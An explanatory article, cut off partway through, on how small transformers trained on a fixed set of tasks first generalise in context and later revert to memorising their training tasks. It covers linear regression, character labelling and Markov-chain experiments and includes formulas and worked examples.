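# The forgetting phenomenon in in-context learning: models that generalise first and memorise later

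## In-context learning and the two predictors a model can settle on

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, after a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", a language model completes "chien" with "dog" (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, 2022). The ability became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and typically tested it with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt and no further training. A model can also answer from associations that training has stored in its weights, as when it translates "chien" correctly with no examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-weights learning.

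The forgetting phenomenon is a shift in the balance between these two predictors during training. When researchers train small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on a fixed, finite set of tasks, the models often learn to solve new tasks from the prompt. With more training, they revert to treating every prompt as one of the training tasks. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) named this "forgetting" in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*; other papers call it transience. Most of the work on it uses linear regression, because the behaviour before and after the reversion has exact formulas in that setting.

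### Linear regression as a test bed

It is hard to tell whether a task in a large language model's prompt is really new. Garg and colleagues worried that such a model might only be looking up one of the vast number of tasks in its training text. To avoid this problem, they trained transformers from scratch on artificial prompts. In their main experiment, a task is a list of 20 numbers, the weight vector $w$. A prompt consists of random inputs $x$, each followed by its output $w^\top x$ (multiply matching entries of $w$ and $x$, then add up), and the model has to predict the output for the last input. A person would solve this by fitting the 20-dimensional equivalent of a line.

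The transformer did about as well as least squares, the standard fitting method and the best possible one here. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It was trained on prompts from 32 million random weight vectors, and even the best match among them would have given an error of around 0.2. A second model, trained on prompts from only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, reached a similar error, although the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.5. Looking up stored vectors therefore cannot explain the result.

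That second model raises an obvious question: how few distinct tasks can one get away with? Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the number of tasks the main variable, and their version of the problem has since become the standard one. Before training starts, the experimenter draws $T$ weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_T$ from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. These are the training tasks, and they stay fixed throughout; $T$ is the task diversity. To make a prompt, the experimenter picks one of them at random, draws fresh inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, also from a standard normal distribution, and computes

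$$y_j = w^\top x_j + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each output from the pairs before it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the squared error of these predictions, averaged over the prompt.

The inputs and noise are new every time, so the model practically never sees the same prompt twice. Only the $T$ weight vectors recur. "Memorising" in this literature therefore means learning the training *tasks*, which a model can do without storing any prompts. Training-task loss is the error on fresh prompts from the $T$ training tasks, while new-task loss is the error on prompts whose weight vector is drawn directly from the normal distribution, one the model has almost certainly never encountered.

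### Two priors, two formulas

What is the best possible prediction, given a prompt with $k$ examples and a further input $x_{k+1}$? Write $S$ for everything in the prompt, $y$ for the unknown output and $f$ for the prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(f-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid S).$$

The variance term does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is $f=\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]$, the average output given the prompt, also called the posterior mean. Predicting this for every prompt also minimises the overall error, as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows for in-context learning in general. In linear regression, the posterior mean equals $\hat w^\top x_{k+1}$, where $\hat w$ is the average weight vector given the prompt.

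That average depends on a prior, meaning the distribution of tasks that one assumes before reading anything. Raventós and colleagues compare two priors. Suppose first that the task must be one of the $T$ training tasks, each equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w_l^\top x_j)^2\Big)} .$$

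The inner sum measures how badly training task $i$ fits the examples by adding up the squared gaps between each actual output $y_j$ and the output that $w_i$ would have produced. The exponential turns a bad fit into a small weight, and dividing by the total makes the weights $p_i$ add up to one. The estimate is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. A given misfit counts more heavily when the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is smaller. This weighted average is the memorising predictor, which the papers call dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

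Suppose instead that the task can be any vector from the standard normal distribution. Then the posterior mean is

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y} .$$

Here $X$ is the table of inputs, with one row for each of the $k$ examples, $\mathbf{y}$ is the column of their outputs, and $I$ is the $d\times d$ identity matrix. This is ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this problem. Without the $\sigma^2 I$ term it would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, the centre of the prior, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the pull is stronger when the data are noisier. The pull weakens as examples accumulate, because $X^\top X$ grows while $\sigma^2 I$ stays fixed.

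Each formula is optimal for prompts that match its prior. On the training tasks, dMMSE predicts better because it uses the fact that only $T$ task vectors are possible, which ridge regression ignores. With 64 training tasks in eight dimensions, three or four examples are usually enough for dMMSE to identify the right vector, while ridge regression needs at least eight to determine the eight unknown numbers. On new tasks, the right vector is not limited to those $T$ possibilities, so ridge regression predicts better.

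The two predictors also differ in what a network must store to compute them. The dMMSE formula includes all $T$ training vectors, so a transformer that computes it must store them in some form in its weights. It uses the prompt only to choose among these stored vectors, so it combines in-context and in-weights learning. Ridge regression needs only the prompt and the noise variance.

Training optimises only for low error on the training tasks, so a model that fully minimised its training loss would compute dMMSE. Ridge regression, which generalises to new tasks, has a higher training loss. Turnbull and Simon (2026) therefore call generalisation in this setting "rather paradoxical" in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*.

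### A worked example with two training tasks

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two predictors can be. Let the training tasks be $w=-1$ and $w=+1$, with $\sigma^2=0.25$, and let the prior for ridge regression be a standard normal. Suppose a new task has $w=0.4$, and the prompt contains one example, $x=1$ and $y=0.4$, which happens to have no noise.

For dMMSE, the error is 0.6 under the task $+1$ and 1.4 under the task $-1$, so the squared errors are 0.36 and 1.96. Dividing these by $2\sigma^2=0.5$ gives 0.72 and 3.92. The difference is 3.2, so $+1$ gets $e^{3.2}\approx 24.5$ times the weight of $-1$, or about 96% against 4%. The weighted average of $+1$ and $-1$ is then 0.92. In one dimension the ridge formula becomes $\sum x_jy_j/(\sum x_j^2+\sigma^2)$, which here is $0.4/1.25=0.32$.

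If the same example appears ten times, the odds in favour of $+1$ rise to $e^{32}$, roughly 80 trillion to one, and dMMSE's estimate is effectively 1.0. Ridge regression gives $4/10.25=0.39$. The table also includes the case where the prompt does come from the training task $w=1$, again with noiseless examples at $x=1$.

| Examples in the prompt | dMMSE, true $w=0.4$ | Ridge, true $w=0.4$ | dMMSE, true $w=1$ | Ridge, true $w=1$ |
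|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

On the training task, dMMSE has essentially the right answer after one example, while ridge regression is still a little short of it after ten. On the new task, whose true value is 0.4, dMMSE does worse with examples than without them. With an empty prompt it predicts 0, an error of 0.4. The error rises to 0.52 after one example and 0.6 after ten. The memorising predictor's prior gives the value 0.4 a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise, so more examples shift all the weight to the closest training task, even though it is wrong.

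Adding examples to the prompt fixes a poor answer if the model is using a generalising predictor, but it can make the answer worse if the model is using a memorising one. In that case, the output shows no sign of doubt.

With more training tasks, spaced 0.1 apart from $-3$ to $3$, dMMSE would give an estimate close to 0.4, and the choice between the predictors would hardly matter. That spacing requires 61 tasks in one dimension, and the number needed for the same coverage multiplies with each added dimension.

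### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues worked mainly in eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples in a prompt and $\sigma^2=0.25$. They trained their base model, an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, or 128 million prompts in all. They repeated this for values of $T$ up to $2^{20}$, about a million. Since both formulas are exact, they could compare predictions as well as error rates. They gave the same prompts to the transformer, dMMSE and ridge regression, and measured how far apart the predictions were.

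With up to about $2^6=64$ training tasks, the transformer tracked dMMSE, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to move away from dMMSE and towards ridge regression, and its error on new tasks fell well below that of dMMSE. This shift left its training loss above the lowest possible value.

The threshold in the paper's abstract is the number of tasks at which the effect of further training changes direction. For each value of $T$, the researchers also trained models on two and four times as many prompts, by using larger batches. Below a point between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra prompts generally brought the model closer to dMMSE. Above that point, they brought the model closer to ridge regression, on training tasks and new tasks alike, even though the training loss rewards dMMSE. Doubling the number of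 training steps put the crossing at the same place. A model somewhat below the threshold may still handle new tasks fairly well when training stops.

Another of their tests shows the same change without averaging over the whole normal distribution. They took pairs of training tasks and tested the models on vectors along the path between them. The middle of the path is a new task, far from both ends. With $2^5$ training tasks the transformer did no better there than dMMSE, with $2^{10}$ it beat dMMSE but did worse than ridge regression, and with $2^{15}$ it did as well as ridge regression.

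At the threshold, dMMSE still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, and the transformer did not. The transformer's match with ridge regression is therefore not a by-product of having so many training tasks that the two formulas nearly agree. The transformer also beat a version of dMMSE with a blurred memory of the training vectors, which Raventós and colleagues built by replacing each vector with a small normal distribution and choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. Blurring spreads the prior out, so this result counts against the idea that the transformer is simply running dMMSE imprecisely, though it could still be falling short of dMMSE in some other way.

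The threshold grows slowly with the size of the problem. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it about doubled each time the dimension doubled, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. These values can't be assumed to hold for other networks, since a smaller transformer with four layers had its threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold is permanent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that it is not.

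The basic effect of task diversity looks solid. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds it in a model simple enough that equations can describe its training. In ten dimensions, the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measure diversity by something other than the number of distinct tasks and also find a transition from specialised to general solutions.

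### Which predictor counts as Bayesian

The title of the 2023 paper calls the generalising behaviour "non-Bayesian", meaning that the model is not Bayesian *with respect to its training distribution*. The term is confusing because ridge regression is the posterior mean under a normal prior, and Raventós and colleagues derive it that way. Earlier work had explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference over the tasks in the training data. If that explanation were complete, a model with a finite set of training tasks would compute dMMSE and fail on all other tasks. Above the threshold it does not, so Raventós and colleagues consider the theory incomplete. Panwar and colleagues use the word in the same way. Their "Bayesian predictor" is the ideal model that has learned the training distribution exactly, and generalising to tasks outside that distribution is a deviation from it.

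Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian "depends on the assumptions". In their account, both predictors are Bayesian, but the memorising one has a discrete prior over the training tasks, while the generalising one has a continuous prior over the distribution from which those tasks came. They also apply this reasoning to training itself. If a learner starts out favouring simple predictors and makes less than full use of the data it sees, settling on ridge regression can be optimal for it, even though dMMSE has the lower training loss.

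They are right on the narrow point, and a coin-tossing experiment shows why it is useful to name the prior. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on sequences from coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads, and another on coins with any probability from 0 to 1. The first setup corresponds to having two training tasks, and the second to having a continuum of them. Each transformer closely matched the exact Bayesian calculation for its own prior. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the two-value prior reduced the first transformer's prediction error by 2.293 bits over 256 tosses, compared with 2.290 for the exact calculation. Both models were Bayesian, with the same architecture and the same test sequences, and differed only in their priors.

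But each transformer in this experiment ended up with the prior of its training data. The experiment leaves out the hard case, which occurs in the regression experiments above the threshold, where the data have a discrete prior but the model behaves as if it had a continuous one. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) summarises the experimental evidence by saying that task diversity "decides which prior the network follows", which is a fair description but does not explain why. The awkward word Raventós and colleagues chose refers to a real gap, because a better solution by the training objective exists and the model has not reached it.

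Wurgaft and colleagues try to fill that gap with their argument about training, which should be judged as a hypothesis about how transformers learn. Calling the outcome Bayesian adds little support by itself, because a very wide range of behaviour can be made to look optimal given enough freedom to choose the prior and the constraints after the fact. The claim therefore has content only to the extent that the assumed preference for simplicity predicts when a model will generalise and when it will stop.

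## The original finding: regression models that generalise and then revert

Most of the comparisons so far use fully trained models. They show that a model with, say, 1,000 training tasks ends up somewhere between dMMSE and ridge regression, but not how it got there. Panwar and colleagues tracked the loss on new tasks throughout training and found that such models reach ridge regression and then move back towards dMMSE, rather than stopping partway to ridge regression.

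Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal announced the finding in a 2023 workshop abstract, *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, where they describe a transformer that "first generalizes to the full distribution of tasks and later forgets it". They published the full experiment at ICLR 2024, in the final version of *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*.

### Twenty models with different numbers of training tasks

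The experiment keeps almost all of the main set-up of Raventós and colleagues, including the eight dimensions, the eight-layer transformer and the 500,000 training steps, but uses 15 examples per prompt. Panwar and colleagues trained 20 models, with the number of training tasks $T$ set to 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $2^{20}$. Every model got 128 million prompts in total, so each task came up about a million times with 128 training tasks, but about 122 times with $2^{20}$.

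Throughout training they measured both the training-task loss and the new-task loss. Ridge regression has about the same average error on both kinds of prompt, so a model whose two losses are low and nearly equal is not exploiting its list of training tasks. (An untrained model has nearly equal losses too, which is why they also have to be low.)

In every run the training-task loss ended up close to zero. The new-task loss behaved very differently depending on $T$.

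| Training tasks | New-task loss during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | never improves much | dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | improves part of the way, then worsens | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | falls to the training-task loss, then worsens | neither |
| 4,096 to 1,048,576 | falls to the training-task loss and stays there | ridge regression |

The main finding is that the models with 128 to 2,048 training tasks generalised fully and then lost part of that ability. At its best step, each did as well on new tasks as on training tasks, and its loss on new tasks matched that of ridge regression. That loss then rose gradually, and at step 500,000 it lay between the values for ridge regression and dMMSE. Only these models matched neither formula at the end of training. Someone who tested only the finished models could conclude that they had never more than partly learned to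 generalise.

The paper is inconsistent about models trained on 16 to 64 tasks. In the main text, Panwar and colleagues label this group "some generalization; no forgetting". In the appendix, they classify the same models as forgetting, and their plots show the new-task loss improving and then getting worse. The appendix text and a figure caption also disagree on whether the new-task loss in this group ever falls to the level of the training-task loss. The plots are more reliable, and they show reversion starting at about 16 tasks rather than 128. The change at 128 tasks is in how far the model generalises before it reverts.

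The models trained on 4,096 or more tasks generalised and did not revert within the run of 500,000 steps. There is some reason to expect that a longer run would end differently for those with 4,096 to 16,384 tasks. Raventós and colleagues used a very similar transformer, and their models in this range moved away from ridge regression when given more training data.

Raventós and colleagues also plotted this reversal, in their smaller four-layer model. When the number of tasks $T$ was below the model's threshold, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression early in training, then moved away as the model approached dMMSE. For most of these values of $T$, the step at which the predictions were closest rose roughly as $T^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it. They were interested in the threshold, though, and used these curves to argue that it didn't merely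 reflect too little training. Panwar and colleagues, by contrast, treated the reversal as a phenomenon in its own right.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

The model's error on new tasks falls and then rises, which is overfitting in one sense. In ordinary overfitting, error rises on fresh data of the same kind as the training data, so experimenters can detect it by holding some of that data back. Here the error on fresh prompts from the training tasks stays low, so an experimenter who held back prompts rather than tasks would miss the problem.

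The reversion cannot be detected from the training loss either, because the loss keeps falling as the model moves from ridge regression towards dMMSE.

### Identifying the predictor from a model's answers

A low loss on new tasks does not prove that a transformer is computing ridge regression, because other methods could reach a similar average. Panwar and colleagues therefore looked at the loss for every number of examples in the prompt. Each predictor has its own curve of error against prompt length, as the worked example with two training tasks showed. A transformer that matches a predictor's curve at every length is much more likely to be computing what that predictor computes than one that matches it at a single length.

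Even when two error curves match, they show only that the errors are the same size. In the one-dimensional example with training tasks at $-1$ and $+1$, one prompt example with $x=1$ and $y=0.4$ led dMMSE to estimate 0.92 and ridge regression to estimate 0.32. If the true weight were 0.62, and noise had lowered the output to 0.4, the estimates would be off by 0.30 in opposite directions, so their squared errors would be identical.

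To get at the estimate itself, Panwar and colleagues recover the weights that a model's answers imply. They keep the examples in the prompt fixed and ask for predictions on a series of test inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$. If the model has in effect settled on some weight vector $\tilde w$, its answers satisfy

$$\hat y'_i=\tilde w^\top x'_i \qquad (i=1,\dots,m).$$

The inputs and answers are known, so with at least eight test inputs one can solve these equations for the eight entries of $\tilde w$ and compare the result with $\hat w_{\text{mem}}$ and $\hat w_{\text{gen}}$ for the same prompt. Panwar and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of linear problem in which tasks do not come from a short fixed list. In these problems, the implied weights agreed with those of the Bayes-optimal predictor, or of a strong substitute where they could not compute the optimal one.

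The probe shows which weight vector a model's answers are consistent with, but not how the network arrives at that vector. Two networks with quite different internal workings could give the same $\tilde w$.

### Forgetting whole families of functions

Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting when the fixed list contained families of functions instead of single tasks. In one experiment, the inputs have ten dimensions, which gives 55 possible products of two input entries (degree-2 monomials), such as $x_1x_3$ or $x_2^2$. Each family uses ten of these products. To make a prompt, the experimenters pick a family from the list, draw ten new weights at random, and use the weighted sum of the family's ten products as the function.

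Since the weights are new every time, no single function recurs in training, and the model can memorise only which sets of ten products occur. The training lists contained between 10 and 5,000 of the about 29 billion possible sets. With long lists, the models learned to handle functions built from sets that were not on the list. Panwar and colleagues report that forgetting occurs in these experiments too, which shows that a model can revert to an abstract feature of its training tasks and not only to a handful of stored vectors. They chose linear regression for the detailed study because the effect is cleanest there.

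### The replication: transient ridge

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues repeated the regression experiment in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) and called the effect "transient ridge". Their transformer is shallower and wider, with two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They trained it for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 prompts, or about 154 million prompts in all. Each prompt had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.125.

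They also replaced the models' separate task lists with one long sequence of tasks and gave each model the first $T$. A model with 64 tasks thus has all the tasks of a model with 32, plus 32 more. Every model has the first task in the sequence, so all of them can be given the same prompts from a task they trained on. All models also started from the same initial weights.

With 16 to 128 training tasks, the new-task loss fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. These models reverted completely, whereas those of Panwar and colleagues with 128 to 2,048 tasks were still between the two solutions when training stopped. With 182 or 256 tasks, the loss rose only part of the way back, and with 362 or more, the models reached ridge regression and stayed there until the end of the run.

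The models' loss on new tasks was lowest early in training, at step 2,570 with 16 training tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128. Even for the 128-task model, nine tenths of training came after this point. With one, two or four training tasks, the loss was lowest within the first 40 steps, when the models had learned almost nothing, so nearly all of their training made them worse at new tasks.

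These step counts do not transfer to other experiments. Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from zero to its maximum over the first 50,000 steps. All the turning points just mentioned fall in that period, when a step at 14,000 moved the weights more than a step at 2,000 did. The task counts do not transfer either. Reversion stopped somewhere above 256 tasks here and above 2,048 in the original experiment, although the two used similar numbers of prompts. The networks, noise levels and batch sizes all differed, and the comparison can't tell which of these moved the boundary. (Panwar and colleagues varied several such settings themselves and kept finding the effect.)

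More recent work has found the same pattern under other conditions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a three-block transformer on noiseless regression. There, a single example is enough to identify the right training task, so memorising helps even sooner. But with few training tasks, the model still improved on new tasks before it got worse. Turnbull and Simon find that error on new tasks also falls and then rises in kernel regression, a much simpler learning method, as the number of training prompts grows.

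"Forgetting" seems too strong a word, because models that have reverted evidently still have some of what they need for new tasks in their weights. Bernstein and colleagues took such models and, in one layer, kept only the directions in the weights to which the model's output was most sensitive on average. Without retraining, this closed roughly half of the gap between the model's performance on new tasks and the best it had reached during training, but its performance on the training tasks got worse.

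### Following the models with joint trajectory PCA

The loss on new tasks shows that a model reverts, but it reduces the model's behaviour to one number. It also doesn't show whether anything changes on the training tasks, where the loss keeps falling. To see more, Carroll and colleagues adapted a method from molecular biology and neuroscience that they call joint trajectory PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points in many dimensions is most spread out. Here each point is a snapshot of one model's behaviour.

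1. Take 512 prompts made from the one task that all models have in common. Each prompt calls for 16 predictions, so a model's answers form a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. Record this list at 2,203 moments in the training of each model. Every model then has a path through a space of 8,192 dimensions.
3. Put the lists from all models and all moments into one large table, and subtract the average of each column.
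4. Run PCA on the whole table. The first component is the direction along which the lists vary most, and the second is the direction, at right angles to it, that accounts for most of the remaining variation.
5. Draw each model's path using only these two components. Then compute the answers that ridge regression and dMMSE would give to the same prompts, and mark them on the same map.

The runs share one table and therefore one map, so their paths can be compared directly. The two formulas enter only in the last step, so the components need not align with the difference between the formulas.

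The first component roughly tracks how far training has progressed, measured by the loss on the shared task, while the second separates ridge regression from dMMSE. When the number of training tasks $T$ is small, the path goes more or less straight to dMMSE. As $T$ grows, the path bends further towards ridge regression before turning to dMMSE. Beyond the threshold, it ends at ridge regression.

This adds to the loss curves by showing that the temporary generalisation also occurs on a *training* task. All 512 prompts come from a task that recurs throughout training, yet for a time the model answers them much as ridge regression would, which is less accurate than using its list of tasks. The generalising stage therefore affects how the model handles all prompts, including those from familiar tasks.

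The bend comes mainly from predictions early in the prompt. Carroll and colleagues found that the third, fourth and fifth predictions, which follow two to four examples, contribute most to the second component. One would expect the two formulas to differ there, because dMMSE needs so few examples to recognise a training task. Later in the prompt, both formulas come close to the right answer on a training task, so switching between them would barely improve a model's predictions.

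The map's two components explain only 27.5% of the variance in the models' answers, so two points that look close together on it may be far apart. Carroll and colleagues also measured the distance between each model's answers and those of the two formulas without reducing the dimensions. These distances are a safer basis for saying that a given model resembles ridge regression.

Curved paths can also be an artefact of PCA, which turns even a random walk into smooth curves with turning points, so a bend by itself is no evidence that anything meaningful happened. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they trust the bend only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks, which they measured separately. The shape of the paths also depends on whether one samples the snapshots evenly over training or more densely near the start. The new-task loss is therefore still the main evidence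 of reversion, and the map is a useful picture of how the change depends on $T$.

### The opposite order in grokking

This order of events may surprise readers who know the literature on neural network training, because the best-known late change in a transformer's behaviour happens in the opposite direction. In grokking, which researchers described in 2022, a small transformer learns modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face. It first memorises the answers to the sums in its training set and fails on all others. Much later, it begins to solve sums it has not seen. Researchers who examined the inner workings of such a network found that it had developed a general procedure for addition.

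Grokking experiments and the regression experiments differ in what the model can memorise. In grokking experiments, the model repeatedly sees a fixed set of questions and answers, so it can store each answer separately. In the regression experiments, only the task vectors recur. To memorise them, a model must infer each vector from many noisy examples, none of which contains it, and learn to recognise from a new prompt which vector applies.

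Grokking and regression with a fixed list of tasks also differ in how generalising affects the training loss. A model that has memorised every sum in its training set and one that can add both get those sums right, and Carroll and colleagues describe the general solution in grokking as having equal loss but being simpler. In regression with a fixed list of tasks, the general solution has a higher training loss than the memorised one.

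In grokking, the late stage of training is puzzling because the model leaves a solution that already fits its data. In the regression experiments, the early stage is harder to explain, because the model adopts a predictor that is not the best one for its training tasks. Its later move to dMMSE lowers the loss, as one would expect of a model that keeps learning. Panwar and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple solutions may be responsible for the early stage, and Carroll and colleagues built their explanation around a measure of complexity.

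## The same reversal in classification and sequence prediction

In linear regression the model predicts a number, whereas a language model chooses the next item from a fixed vocabulary. Several groups have trained small transformers on tasks closer to language modelling and found the same reversal. Singh, Chan and colleagues found it with images of handwritten characters in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Panwar and colleagues announced their regression result the same year.

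### Labelling characters from the prompt or from memory

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. The main experiment uses 1,600 characters, each with a label that stays fixed during training. A training prompt has eight labelled images followed by a query image whose label the model has to predict. Three of the eight images show the same character as the query, three show another character, and the other two show one further character each. Because the query's label and a wrong label both appear three times, picking the most common label doesn't work.

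The model can get the answer in two ways. It can find the images in the prompt that show the query's character and copy their label, which is in-context learning, or it can recognise the character and recall the label from its weights, which is in-weights learning. Both give the right answer on every training prompt, so training accuracy, which reached 100%, cannot be used to distinguish them.

Singh and colleagues separated in-context from in-weights learning with two sets of test prompts. In the in-context test, the prompt shows four images each of two characters, and the experimenters randomly assign the labels 0 and 1 for every prompt. Labels stored during training therefore don't help, and guessing between 0 and 1 is right 50% of the time. In the in-weights test, the labels are those from training, but none of the eight images shows the query's character. The model therefore can't copy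 the answer from the prompt, and a random guess is right once in 1,600 tries.

Chan and colleagues devised this set-up in 2022 and trained for 500,000 steps, at which point in-context learning showed no sign of weakening. Singh and colleagues trained the same 12-layer model for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked some time after 500,000 steps, then gradually fell back towards 50%, which they described as the ability disappearing. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. As in regression, the model was not storing prompts, since it saw at most 1.6 billion of roughly $10^{27}$ possible ones.

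The choice of test affects when the decline becomes visible. In a stricter test, Singh and colleagues swapped the usual labels of the two characters in the prompt, so that a model following the prompt gives one answer and a model following its weights gives the other. They used this test in shorter experiments with precomputed image features. With 1,600 characters, the model never followed the prompt more than half the time. With 12,800 characters, the extra ones made by rotating and flipping images, it did so for a while and then stopped. The ordinary in-context test showed no decline during that run. It uses the labels 0 and 1, which don't compete with any labels stored in the model's weights, so a model can pass it well after it has begun to favour its stored labels over conflicting ones in the prompt.

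The effect also occurs without images. Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with the vectors that represent words and word fragments in Meta's LLaMA language models, grouping similar vectors into 3,200 classes of five. In-context learning faded in all eight datasets they built this way, and it faded faster than with images. From one set of starting weights, in-context learning never appeared. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the image experiment and reports the same early rise and gradual decline.

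### Why memorising wins when both strategies work

The decline is harder to explain in the character task than in regression, because copying from the prompt already solves every training prompt. In regression, dMMSE has a strictly lower training loss than ridge regression, so reverting to it reduces the loss. Chan and colleagues had seen in-context learning fade when some training prompts did not contain the query's character, but those prompts required the model to store labels. Singh and colleagues found that it also faded when every training prompt contained the query's character.

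Singh and colleagues conjecture that the two strategies are equally accurate but differ in loss. The model outputs a probability for each label, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.010 and a probability of 0.999 about 0.001, so the loss can keep falling long after every answer is correct. To copy a label, the model must match the query to images in the prompt using attention, which spreads some weight over everything it reads, including the wrong labels. A stored association avoids this problem, so it can reach a lower loss. They did not test this explanation.

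A later experiment gives some support to the idea that memorising is worthwhile because matching is imperfect. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a much smaller model with two attention layers, using 12,800 characters and two labelled images per prompt. In-context learning persisted when the query was identical to an image in the prompt, rather than another drawing of the same character. This fits the explanation, because identical images are easier to match than two people's handwriting. The difference from regression would then be one of degree. Memorising has an advantage in both tasks, but in regression one can calculate it from two formulas, whereas in the character task it depends on how well a particular network can compare images.

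In-context learning also seems to decline only when there is a stable set of labels to memorise. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reassigned the labels in every training prompt, and its models differed in how early and how consistently in-context learning emerged, but not in the level they reached.

The 2025 experiment also showed that the strategy the model reverts to still depends on the prompt. When neither the query's character nor its label appeared in the prompt, the small model did barely better than chance, even at the end of training. But when the right label was in the prompt, attached to the wrong image, the model picked it from the two labels there 98.7% of the time. It had learned to take its candidate labels from the prompt and choose between them using its weights, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning.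 This strategy coexisted with in-context learning from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end of training the model gave the label stored in its weights every time the prompt contradicted it.

The end state is therefore more like dMMSE than the phrase "in-weights learning" suggests. Like dMMSE, the small character model uses its prompt to choose among stored associations but does not learn new ones from it.

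### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Sequence prediction, unlike character labelling, has a neat pair of formulas to compare a model with. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used it to follow the reversal in more detail. Their tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. With ten symbols, a chain is a $10\times10$ table $P$, whose entry $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $b$ follows $a$. Before training, the experimenters draw $T$ random tables, with $T$ between 4 and 2,048, and keep them fixed. Each training prompt is a new sequence of 512 symbols from one of these chains, so the model sees the same tasks repeatedly but with new sequences, as in the regression experiments. The model is a two-layer transformer that predicts every next symbol.

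Park and colleagues describe four algorithms that a model could use. Two of them generalise, meaning that they ignore the list of training chains. The cruder one counts single symbols: if 30% of the symbols so far are $b$, it predicts $b$ with probability 0.3. The better one counts pairs. If the current symbol is $a$, it predicts $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1+n_{ab}}{10+n_a},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of earlier times $a$ occurred and $n_{ab}$ the number of those times that $b$ came next. The added 1 and 10 come from the prior, under which every possible row of the table is equally likely, so this is the generalising predictor for Markov chains, the counterpart of ridge regression.

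A two-symbol sequence shows why counting pairs matters. After ABABABA, counting single symbols gives B a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Counting pairs (with 2 symbols instead of 10) gives $(1+3)/(2+3)$, or 80%, because B followed each of the three earlier As.

The other two algorithms memorise. They average the training tables, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\,P_i(a,b),\qquad p_i\propto q_i\,L_i .$$

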